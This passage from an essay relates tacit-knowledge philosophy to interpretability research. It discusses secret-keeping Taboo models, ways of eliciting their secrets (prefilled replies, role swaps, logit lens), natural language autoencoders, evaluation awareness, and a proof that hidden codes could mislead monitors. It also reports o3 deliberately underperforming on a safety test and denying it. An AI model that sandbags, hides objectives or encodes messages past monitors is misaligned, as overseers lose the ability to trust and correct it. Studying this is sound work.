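This subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w* and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the model can no longer give the Eiffel Tower's location after this change, the information probably mattered, although the subtraction may have damaged something else. If the model still outputs "Paris", we cannot conclude that it never used the information, because the network may store a second copy elsewhere.

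Activation patching replaces the information. Researchers could take the part of the activation along *w* from a prompt about the Colosseum and substitute it for the same part in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. If the model then answers "Rome", that part carries information about location that the network uses. Swapping Texas for California was a test of this kind.

### What each position allows

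These writers could accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether the model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. For Collins it does not, because it does not belong to any society, and for Polanyi it does not, because it is not alive. Thornton would want evidence that the model grasps the fact through concepts, which a causal diagram does not provide. On Davies's account, as Budding applies it, the model has tacit knowledge of the fact to the extent that a common factor produces its answers about the tower. Thalmann grants networks a "thin, performance-based know-how" within the domain of their training, but gives most of the credit to the people and institutions that train, check and correct them.

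Interpretability researchers don't need to settle whether a trained network knows anything. They need only describe what it has learned, whether that information is decodable, and whether the network uses it. Information is decodable when a probe can read it from the activations, and the network uses it when changing the information changes what the network does. Someone who agrees with Davies may call some of this tacit knowledge, while someone who agrees with Collins may call it mechanism.

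Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge remain useful even if we leave open whether a network knows anything. If Thornton is right, Collins classified tasks and processes by what keeps them from being described, and overlooked the person who knows. That is a serious fault in a theory of human knowledge. But a network's processes can also go undescribed because nobody asked, because the description is of no use to the network itself, or because the competence depends on a community, and we can investigate each of these obstacles without first settling whether the network has knowledge.

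## Relational tacit knowledge: what a model could say but does not

People know many things that they could say but don't. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, and defines it as knowledge that could be made explicit but hasn't been, for contingent reasons to do with relations between people. Until somebody states it, Collins observes, it looks and feels just like the deeper kinds of tacit knowledge, and a newcomer has to spend time with people who have it to learn it. So an investigator who can't get a person or a language model to state something can't tell from that failure alone whether the knowledge is merely unstated or is of a deeper kind.

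### The laser builders

Much of what the laser builders in Collins's study lacked was relational tacit knowledge. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The laboratory had first run it two years earlier. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports on interviews at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

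Secrecy played a part. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British laboratories, which were competing with one another, withheld information more subtly by answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing. Visitors cannot ask about a detail if they don't realize it might matter.

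Other details were missing from the instructions because nobody knew they mattered. The laser needs an electrical pulse too short for an arc to form in the gas. Inductance resists sudden changes in current, so the top lead had to be short, but builders copied it without understanding why. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed from earlier experience that another laboratory's laser depended on its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant.

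The instructions also included requirements that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Someone reading a network's weights similarly has every specification but no indication of which ones matter.

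### Why people leave things unsaid, and why models do

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) sorted the reasons into types, using another experiment that was hard to replicate. Russian physicists had measured how long a sapphire crystal rings after it starts to vibrate. Western laboratories could not match their results for about twenty years, until a Russian scientist came to work with a group in Glasgow.

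Scientists keep some knowledge, such as the tricks of the trade, to themselves. The obvious counterpart is a model trained to keep a secret. But a scientist usually has a reason for keeping a secret and could decide to tell it, whereas training may only have made certain words improbable in the model's output.

In 2001 Collins also classed details that a journal has no room for as concealed knowledge. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary of his 2010 book, lists the time and cost of explaining as a separate reason that knowledge goes unstated, and such knowledge is better called logistically demanding. A large model has plenty of it. For example, somebody could ask a model what it associates with each of 50,000 villages, but nobody has. Questioning a model is easier than questioning a person, because a program can ask all 50,000 questions overnight, though someone still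 has to read and check the answers.

Collins's term "mismatched salience" covers cases where two people attend to different things. The Glasgow group hung its crystals on threads about as long as those planned for the final instrument, while the Russian visitor used very short ones. A drawing in the Russians' book showed a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic, so the knowledge did not get across even though it was in print. For a model, the equivalent is knowledge that testers never ask about. A hospital might test a chatbot on drug doses but never check whether its advice changes with the patient's apparent income. Comparing a few hundred answers would settle the matter, but only if someone thought to do it. In Glasgow, the two sides worked at the same bench, so each could notice what the other was missing. A model that answers test questions one by one gives its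 testers little help of that kind.

Ostensive knowledge has to be shown. The thread needed grease, and the Russians had written that pork fat was important, but there are no words for the right amount. One Glasgow scientist could tell from the band of grease on the crystal that there was "not quite enough". Similarly, when a feature has no ready name, interpretability researchers display the texts that activate it most strongly and hope that the reader gets the idea. But the researchers are doing the pointing, not the network, and the reader may get a different idea from the one the network uses. With the crystal, such mistakes showed up as a shorter ringing time. The closest equivalent for a feature is to test the reader's idea by having them predict the result of an intervention.

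The short lead is an example of unrecognised knowledge, which people use without realising that it matters. The counterpart in a model is a disposition it does not normally report, such as a tendency to behave differently when it represents that it is being tested. Once the laser builders learned about inductance, they could tell the next visitor, but a model will go on describing itself as before, even after a researcher discovers and publishes its disposition, unless somebody retrains it.

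The name "relational" may not fit all these cases. The philosophers Léna Soler and Sjoerd Zwart question both the definition of the category and its name. They find a serious asymmetry between it and the other two kinds, and raise the case of individual, intellectual tacit knowledge, for which Collins's scheme seems to have no place. For example, a mathematician who works alone may rely for years on an assumption she has never put into words but easily could. Her assumption meets Collins's requirement that the knowledge be explicable, but not his requirement that relations between people explain why nobody has explicated it.

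The first requirement carries over to networks, but the second applies only if we stretch "relations between people" to include the relation between a model and whoever is prompting it. Soler and Zwart recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should specify for whom, when, and in which of Collins's four senses of "explicable". This advice is useful for language models because a researcher with the model's file can easily see information that a user at a website can't get.

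### The Taboo experiment

Researchers can compare methods for extracting a secret from a model when they already know the secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made twenty such models, named after the party game Taboo, each with one secret word, a common English noun such as "smile". They made each one by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on conversations in which an assistant gives hints about the word and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The word never appeared in the conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints. It also learned never to say the word or confirm a correct guess.

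The black-box methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. The researchers asked for the word directly, tried more devious prompts, and began the model's reply with "My secret word is" for it to complete. They also gave the first model's hints to a second language model, which guessed the word.

The white-box methods used the activations. One was the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it were the last. Normally, only the final activation goes through the weights *U* that turn it into a score for every token. The logit lens applies them early, here at layer 32:

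*p* = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*₃₂))

The function norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" rose sharply in layers 30 to 37 at points where a noun might have come next, such as after "a" or "the", although the model never wrote the word. The researchers averaged each word's probability over the whole reply, discarded words the model had used, and guessed the most probable remaining word. For the other white-box method, they picked the sparse autoencoder features that were strongest across the reply and looked up the word that went with each.

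| Method | Uses activations? | Secret found in at least one of ten attempts | Correct over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | No | 0% | 0% |
| Devious prompts | No | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, before any hints | No | 15% | 2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, after three turns of the game | No | 70% | 57.5% |
| Second model guessing from the hints | No | 95% | 54.5% |
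| Logit lens, one guess | Yes | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | Yes | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | Yes | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | Yes | 55% | 35% |

The white-box methods clearly beat direct questions, but the best method was to have another model play the game, which reached 95%. Cywiński and colleagues discount this as a general strategy because a model hiding an objective would not give hints about it. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the white-box results, which came from activations recorded while the model was giving hints. The logit lens reached 75% only with five guesses per attempt, so that figure is not comparable with the single-guess figures above. The researchers had also chosen layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there, and an investigator who knew none of the secrets could not have chosen it that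 way.

### Secrets that are harder to guess

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a broader test by the same group, kept the Taboo game and added two new kinds of secret. One model learned to obey an instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without ever revealing it. The instruction was written in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like gibberish. Another model learned to answer questions about health or clothes as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying that it knew the user's gender. Its answers looked harmless, so its secret was much harder to spot than a Taboo word.

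A small language model played the auditor. It saw one exchange, together with whatever a given method had extracted, and guessed the secret. To choose which sparse autoencoder features to show it, the researchers scored each feature *f* by

score(*f*) = (average strength of *f*) × log(1/*d*)

where *d* is the fraction of all text on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about thirteen times as high as an equally strong one that is active on every second token. The formula favours features that are unusual as well as strong.

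The white-box evidence improved the auditor's guesses in most settings when the secret-keeping models were answering ordinary questions. The same kind of evidence from the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret, mostly did not help, so the improvement came from the secret and not from the auditor's general knowledge. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

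On prompts that demanded the secret outright, supplying the start of the reply worked best. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on both new kinds of secret when the reply already began with "My secret is:" or when the model was made to write the user's side of the conversation. (For gender, blind guessing would succeed half the time.) The second method came from earlier work, based on the idea that training a model to keep secrets as the assistant may not stop it from revealing them when it writes as the user. The obstacle was relational in this case, since changing the model's role in the conversation was enough to remove it.

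White-box methods also helped on these prompts, but less. An important reason, according to Cywiński and colleagues, is that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret. The secret is then still in the weights, but the activations, which the tools read, don't represent it. Failing to find a secret during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Nearly every method, black-box or white-box, failed to elicit the Taboo word on these prompts. Training had strongly suppressed one English word, and success improved notably when the researchers supplied the start of the reply and asked for the word in another language. If nobody had known there was a word to find, the earlier failures might have looked like evidence of a much deeper kind of tacit knowledge. The case fits Collins's remark that relational tacit knowledge feels like the other kinds until somebody states it.

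In an earlier draft of the study, the Taboo and gender models were trained only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased their activations towards the secrets and, in the Taboo case, made the secret unrealistically easy to read, so the white-box methods looked better than they were. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. The first Taboo experiment didn't include unrelated chat, so its white-box figures may also be too high. All these secrets also came from a single, short round of training. A secret that developed over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network.

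### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to make a disposition explicit would be to ask the model about it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the trained models could. One trained on insecure code reported that its code was insecure. Models with a hidden trigger could sometimes identify that they had one, but could not by default output the trigger itself.

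Training on the behaviour alone also changed what the model reported about it. This is surprising, because the laser builders' short lead suggests that learning a behaviour should not by itself change what the learner reports. In Budding's terms, perhaps a common factor was responsible for both changes. But a model may also produce a description because it sounds plausible for such a model, and researchers can rule that out only if they know what they trained into it.

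A model's reports about itself can also be wrong in ways that its answers do not reveal. The gender model used its secret in its advice but denied having it, because its training had rewarded both. Claude wrongly said that it adds by carrying the 1, though no one had trained it to hide its method. In a less artificial case, Schoen and colleagues (cited by Cywiński and colleagues) documented OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperforming on a fictional safety evaluation and then denying it.

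Self-reports seem most useful for dispositions, which show up in behaviour, and least useful for mechanisms. If a model describes itself as fond of risk, a tester can offer it a hundred gambles and count how often it picks the riskier option. But testing Claude on sums could not have shown that its account of addition was false, because the schoolbook method it described gives the same answers as the method it used.

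### Why interpretability does best here

Relational tacit knowledge is the most favourable case for interpretability because researchers could already understand the statement they are looking for. "The secret word is smile", for example, uses only familiar concepts and fits on one line. Researchers also know what a correct answer would look like before they start, so they can score a method and improve it. They have neither advantage when studying a feature that has no human description.

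The reasons Collins gives for knowledge going unsaid also don't change the knowledge itself. If a model knows the user's gender and uses it, something in its activations must carry that information at the time. The investigator has to find the information and name it, which is a much smaller task than explaining how the model learned it or how it shapes a paragraph of advice. By the tests for an articulation, a secret word read correctly with the logit lens is highly usable but very incomplete, because it identifies what the model is hiding without explaining how the model hides it.

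The same features help the black-box methods at least as much. A model can inadvertently reveal a one-line secret in its output, or another model can guess it, and in both studies a black-box method got the best results. White-box methods still have advantages. They need no cooperation from the model, and an auditor has more reason to believe a suspicion when the activations and the output independently support it. But the experiments so far have not included a secret that only white-box methods could find.

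Real capacities rarely consist of relational knowledge alone. When Lowney gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, Collins objected that craftsmen, like everyone else, usually draw on all three kinds of tacit knowledge at once. The same is true of the Taboo model. Its secret word is easy to state, but extracting it does not explain how the model produces a good hint, a skill that nobody has described. Nor does it explain what makes a hint fair or too revealing, which depends on what people who play such games will accept.

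### One item at a time

Collins writes that relational tacit knowledge can easily become explicit, "at least a bit at a time". The qualification matters, because two claims are easily confused:

1. For every item, there is a time at which somebody has stated it.
2. There is a time at which somebody has stated every item.

Even if every item is eventually stated, there may never be a time when all of them have been. For example, if investigators state 100 items a month, oldest first, while 1,000 new ones arrive each month, they will eventually reach every item. But after a year they will have stated 1,200 of 12,000, and the number left will keep growing by 900 a month.

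In the sapphire study, Collins argued that as long as science develops, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them and part of the skill spreads only by personal contact. Collins and Thorne (2026) repeat the point in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, where they write that as a science matures, some of what is tacit becomes explicit, "but never all of it".

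New items of tacit knowledge keep arriving even after a network is trained and its weights no longer change, so even patient investigators may not be able to finish. The model with the encoded instruction got its secret from the prompt, so a different prompt could give the same weights a different secret. New questions also make old details worth stating, as the Glasgow group found with its threads. And developers replace or retrain their models, often within months.

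Optimists can reasonably reply that investigators need not proceed item by item. One account of the small modular-addition network's method covers every sum it can do, so nobody has to list them. If similar accounts were available for most of what a large model has learned, investigators might clear the backlog faster than it grew. This is probably the best hope for stating everything the model has learned, and it depends on how much of that learning follows rules short enough to write down.

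Collins gave an early example of knowledge that appears impossible to state in full. In algebra, *x* means the same thing whether it is written in chalk or ink, on Monday or Tuesday. It may stand for something different in the next equation, and a capital *X* is sometimes a different symbol. One can state any of these rules, but as the list gets longer, it comes to resemble a record of every past use of *x*, which cannot guide the next use. Lowney's phrase "inexhaustibly explicit" seems to fit this sort of knowledge, because there is always more to state.

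Collins later admitted that his early writings did not separate the three kinds, and the rules for *x* may belong with collective knowledge. If so, what remains unstated about a model could be a mixture of things that more work would make explicit and rules that no list could fully capture. Investigators would have trouble telling how much there was of each, because they could not tell which sort an unstated item was. This does little harm for many purposes, such as finding out whether a model is hiding the user's gender, which requires only one item. But showing that the model is hiding nothing requires the whole list and a reason to think it is complete.

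## How much of a network's internal state can be put into words

Most tools for reading a network's activations require an investigator to have something in mind to look for. A probe reads one chosen piece of information, and someone searching for a secret word already knows that there is one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that doesn't require this, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA takes one activation and produces a few short passages of English about it, along with a score for how much of the activation those passages preserve. The score measures something other than how much of a network's internal state people can put into words, although it looks like a direct measure of that.

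### From an activation to English and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. A language model normally begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token in its prompt. The verbaliser's prompt contains one special token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software replaces that token's numbers with the rescaled activation, and the verbaliser then generates four or five snippets of text. Its prompt does not include the text that the original model was processing.

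The reconstructor sees only the verbaliser's text. It is a copy of the same model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from, which for most of the Claude models was about two-thirds of the way through. It reads the description, and a last learned adjustment turns its own final activation into a guess *ĥ* at the original activation *h*. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

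average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

A sparse autoencoder works on the same principle as an NLA, but it uses a list of features instead of a paragraph. The NLA's loss doesn't require the paragraph to be meaningful, or even to be in English, so its two models could in theory satisfy it by passing gibberish between them.

In early experiments, a plain copy of a language model produced nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, a kind of input it had never been trained on. In some runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to there by describing what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learned to produce the summary from the activation, and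 the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude had seen only the text, so at this stage an NLA is learning to say what a well-informed reader would guess the activation contains.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the summaries. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more probable. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting far from the style the verbaliser learned in the warm start helps keep the text readable.

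### What the score measures

The score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that always guesses the average scores 0.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. An NLA rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.7, 0.1), a squared error of 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. It rebuilds (0, 1) as (0.4, 0.8), a squared error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. The average error is 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

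The warm start typically gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. These scores don't show that English can express 60 to 80% of what is in an activation, or that the rest can't be put into words.

The share of variance an NLA recovers can differ from the share of information it recovers. If a hidden trigger moved activations along a direction that accounted for a thousandth of the variance, an NLA could miss the trigger and lose only 0.001 in FVE. The missing 20 to 40% of variance could also be mostly noise that no later layer uses. Some of it may be expressible but left out because a description is limited to about 500 tokens, and some may be hard to express in any number of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this last kind of information "unverbalizable" and suggest, as a possible example, a model that cannot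 describe its own hidden trigger although mechanistic tools can detect it. They don't know how much unverbalizable information there is and can't determine it from the FVE.

The score also applies to single activations, each from one layer at one token. A perfect NLA would describe what the network represents at that moment, but not how it got there. If an NLA showed that Claude represents "95" after reading 36 + 59, we would still not know that two parallel paths produced it.

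### Rabbits, Russian and tests

Some of the descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm by other means. Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, tends to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line about a starving rabbit. The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether this mattered, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. The difference between them, Δ, gave a direction to add to the model's real activation at the line break:

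*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended its lines with "mouse" or "house", but the edit succeeded in only about half of the attempts. Other attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Completely replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in this model. The description evidently identified something that influences the rhyme, but not precisely enough to control it.

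Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model began replying, and rarely to any other foreign language. One prompt mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. The references to Russian began before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. This is probably the most convincing of the case studies, because the training data is evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. It also shows why it is useful that the NLA doesn't need to be given a question, since researchers would be unlikely to ask whether the model represented an English-speaking user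 as Russian.

The best-known results concern evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of it on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never said it suspected a test. It was under 1% in conversations from real users who had opted in to training.

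These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, obtained a description for each token, and had a language model grade the descriptions. One positive grade was enough to count the whole transcript as showing awareness of being tested. If the grades were independent, a positive rate of 0.6% per description would mark 26% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is useful for comparing conditions but is not calibrated, so 26% is not the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested. The low percentage for real conversations makes it unlikely that random false alarms explain the other percentages.

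A more serious difficulty is that the descriptions are hard to interpret. One description counted as a sign of test awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format", but a network could register that format without representing that it is being tested. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA descriptions showed awareness less often than the model openly stated it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the open statement showed no sign of awareness.

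To check the measure, the researchers made prompts more realistic, which mostly lowered it. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, which raised or lowered it accordingly. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that these results show only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. A state that represented how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. Their objection works well against the realism edits but less well against the activation changes, because the researchers derived the direction from a prompt that explicitly said the model was being tested. Even so, that direction may represent the topic of testing, which a verbaliser could report whether or not the model was applying it to itself.

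NLAs also make false claims. In the couplet example, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers read for themes and repetition. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the FVE rose, which suggests that better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate.

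### Why a false sentence can give a good reconstruction

The reconstructor only needs enough information to tell one activation from others. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a description saying that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstruction would be just as close if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing. A claim about what a state does can change the reconstruction, as "mouse" did, but the score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the original activation, and a false claim can bring it closer.

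Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, so reconstruction does depend somewhat on whether the claims are true. But the trend was noisy, and the claims were all about the text the model was reading. Nobody has shown that it holds for claims about the model's own processing, which investigators can't check by rereading the prompt.

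Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can settle the matter. Let π be any rule that swaps texts one for one, so that descriptions of rabbits become descriptions of tax law and so on. Apply π to everything the verbaliser (AV) writes, and have the reconstructor (AR) undo it before reading:

AR(π⁻¹(π(AV(*h*)))) = AR(AV(*h*))

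Every reconstruction is exactly the same as before, and so is every score, but a human reader would now be badly misled.

The proof shows that such a code is possible, not that real NLAs use one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor doesn't rely on exact wording. These tests would miss a code that consistently substituted one *meaning* for another, because a paraphrase preserves meaning. A code that did this throughout is unlikely, since the descriptions usually get the theme of the text right. But getting the theme right is only weak evidence that a description is also right about what the model is doing with that theme.

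Codes do arise in simpler settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on synthetic texts with exactly known content, and all five runs developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A reconstructor that had not trained with the same verbaliser mostly could not use this wording. Dingeto also tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, by replacing specific claims in its descriptions with false ones. The reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound because the method is insensitive; a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist.

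### What readers can learn from the descriptions

Researchers have since moved from scoring the reconstructions to testing what a reader can learn from the text. Denamganaï gave language-model judges several short accounts of a conversation, one of them true, and asked them to rank the accounts using only an NLA's description. A score of 0% is how well a judge does with descriptions shuffled between conversations, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judges did well when the false accounts came from other conversations. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, a judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, another open model. The same judge scored 92 to 100% when it could read the conversation.

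Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which could not be determined from the conversation alone. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, even though "the hint caused the answer" is easy to put into words. An NLA's failure to describe something in an activation is therefore poor evidence that it can't be put into words.

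The most encouraging result is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer, wording each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the document. Its activations evidently carried facts about the author that it could not report when asked, which is close to Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Here too, the knowledge could be put into words without interpretability, since a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered far more accurately from the documents alone.

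NLAs can also help describe how a model has changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) subtracted a model's original activations from those of versions trained to hide a word in the game of Taboo. NLA descriptions of the difference revealed the hidden word for most versions.

More training does not reliably fix an NLA's failures. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several NLAs through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Details useful to the reconstructor had probably displaced details useful to a reader.

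The researchers also tried rewarding NLAs for truthful descriptions, using a language model to check the descriptions against the text. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, and the baseline NLA wrongly said it came from Berkeley and Loyola. An NLA rewarded for truth throughout training avoided such mistakes by becoming vague, and called the same text an "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward only for a short period at the end of training reduced false claims without much of this vagueness. But the checker neither rewarded nor penalized claims about the internal state of the model being described, because it had nothing to check them against.

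Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a description may lack useful information, none of which implies that the information can't be put into words. The activation may not contain it, mentioning it may not improve reconstruction, or the NLA may not yet have learned to mention it.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a way to check the claims that matter most. An investigator could describe separately what identifies a state and what the state supposedly does, edit the second description, and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into an intervention on the model, as in the mouse experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score never supported that claim. If it does, the investigator can see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts. They point out that when the claim is that a production model has a hidden objective or suspects it is being tested, there is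 no known truth to check it against. Even so, a claim deserves more trust if it has passed a test it could have failed than if it merely reads well.

### Concepts for which people have no word

An NLA can only describe an activation in the language it started with. A network that has taught itself a skill beyond any human's may use concepts that this language has no words for. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters.

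AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers assumed that it prefers one line of play to another because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction *v* in the network's activations. They searched for *v* by solving

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ is the activation at step *t* of the line that AlphaZero chose and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of an inferior line. In words, the concept must be at least as strong all along the chosen line as along the rejected one. (For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.) Keeping ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the sizes of *v*'s entries, small removes whatever the concept doesn't need.

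This produced many candidate concepts. To see which were useful, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept. They kept the concept only if this student then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. In the examples they report, a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped about a quarter of the rest because patterns in human games could reconstruct them at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

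Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, but no description of the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
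| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

These percentages represent 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. All four players improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts, so some of the gain may come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style.

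One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, this player moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move left Black's king slightly weaker, and in one line of play that weakness justified giving up the queen a few moves later. The lesson on another concept, which involved accepting a loss of material in return for space, was unsuccessful. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before that lesson and rejected it in another afterwards.

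Existing words may be enough to describe these concepts. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained the bishop move in ordinary chess terms, calling it "clever as it provokes h6". Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways because it lacks human habits about which ideas suit which positions. The study could not have found concepts that people could never learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien, because the researchers had selected for concepts that were easy to teach. The discarded 97.6% were not necessarily alien, since many may have been useless or specific to a single position.

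Schut and colleagues remark that communicating what only machines know may require new language, though they used examples instead. John Hewitt, Been Kim and colleagues have proposed coining new words for machine concepts. If chess players called the bishop manoeuvre "hooking", they could say that a position is wrong for hooking, argue about whether a famous game contained any, and combine the word with others they already know. These are advantages over a set of puzzles. But players would at first need the same puzzles to learn how to use the word, and they could generalise from those puzzles in more than one way, just as they could continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in more than one way.

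When a word names a network's concept, researchers can measure how strongly *v* is present in a position that no learner has seen, and compare the result with what a learner calls hooking. This is an unusual advantage, since people who teach each other ordinary words can only compare one speaker's usage with another's.

### Whether teaching by example is articulation

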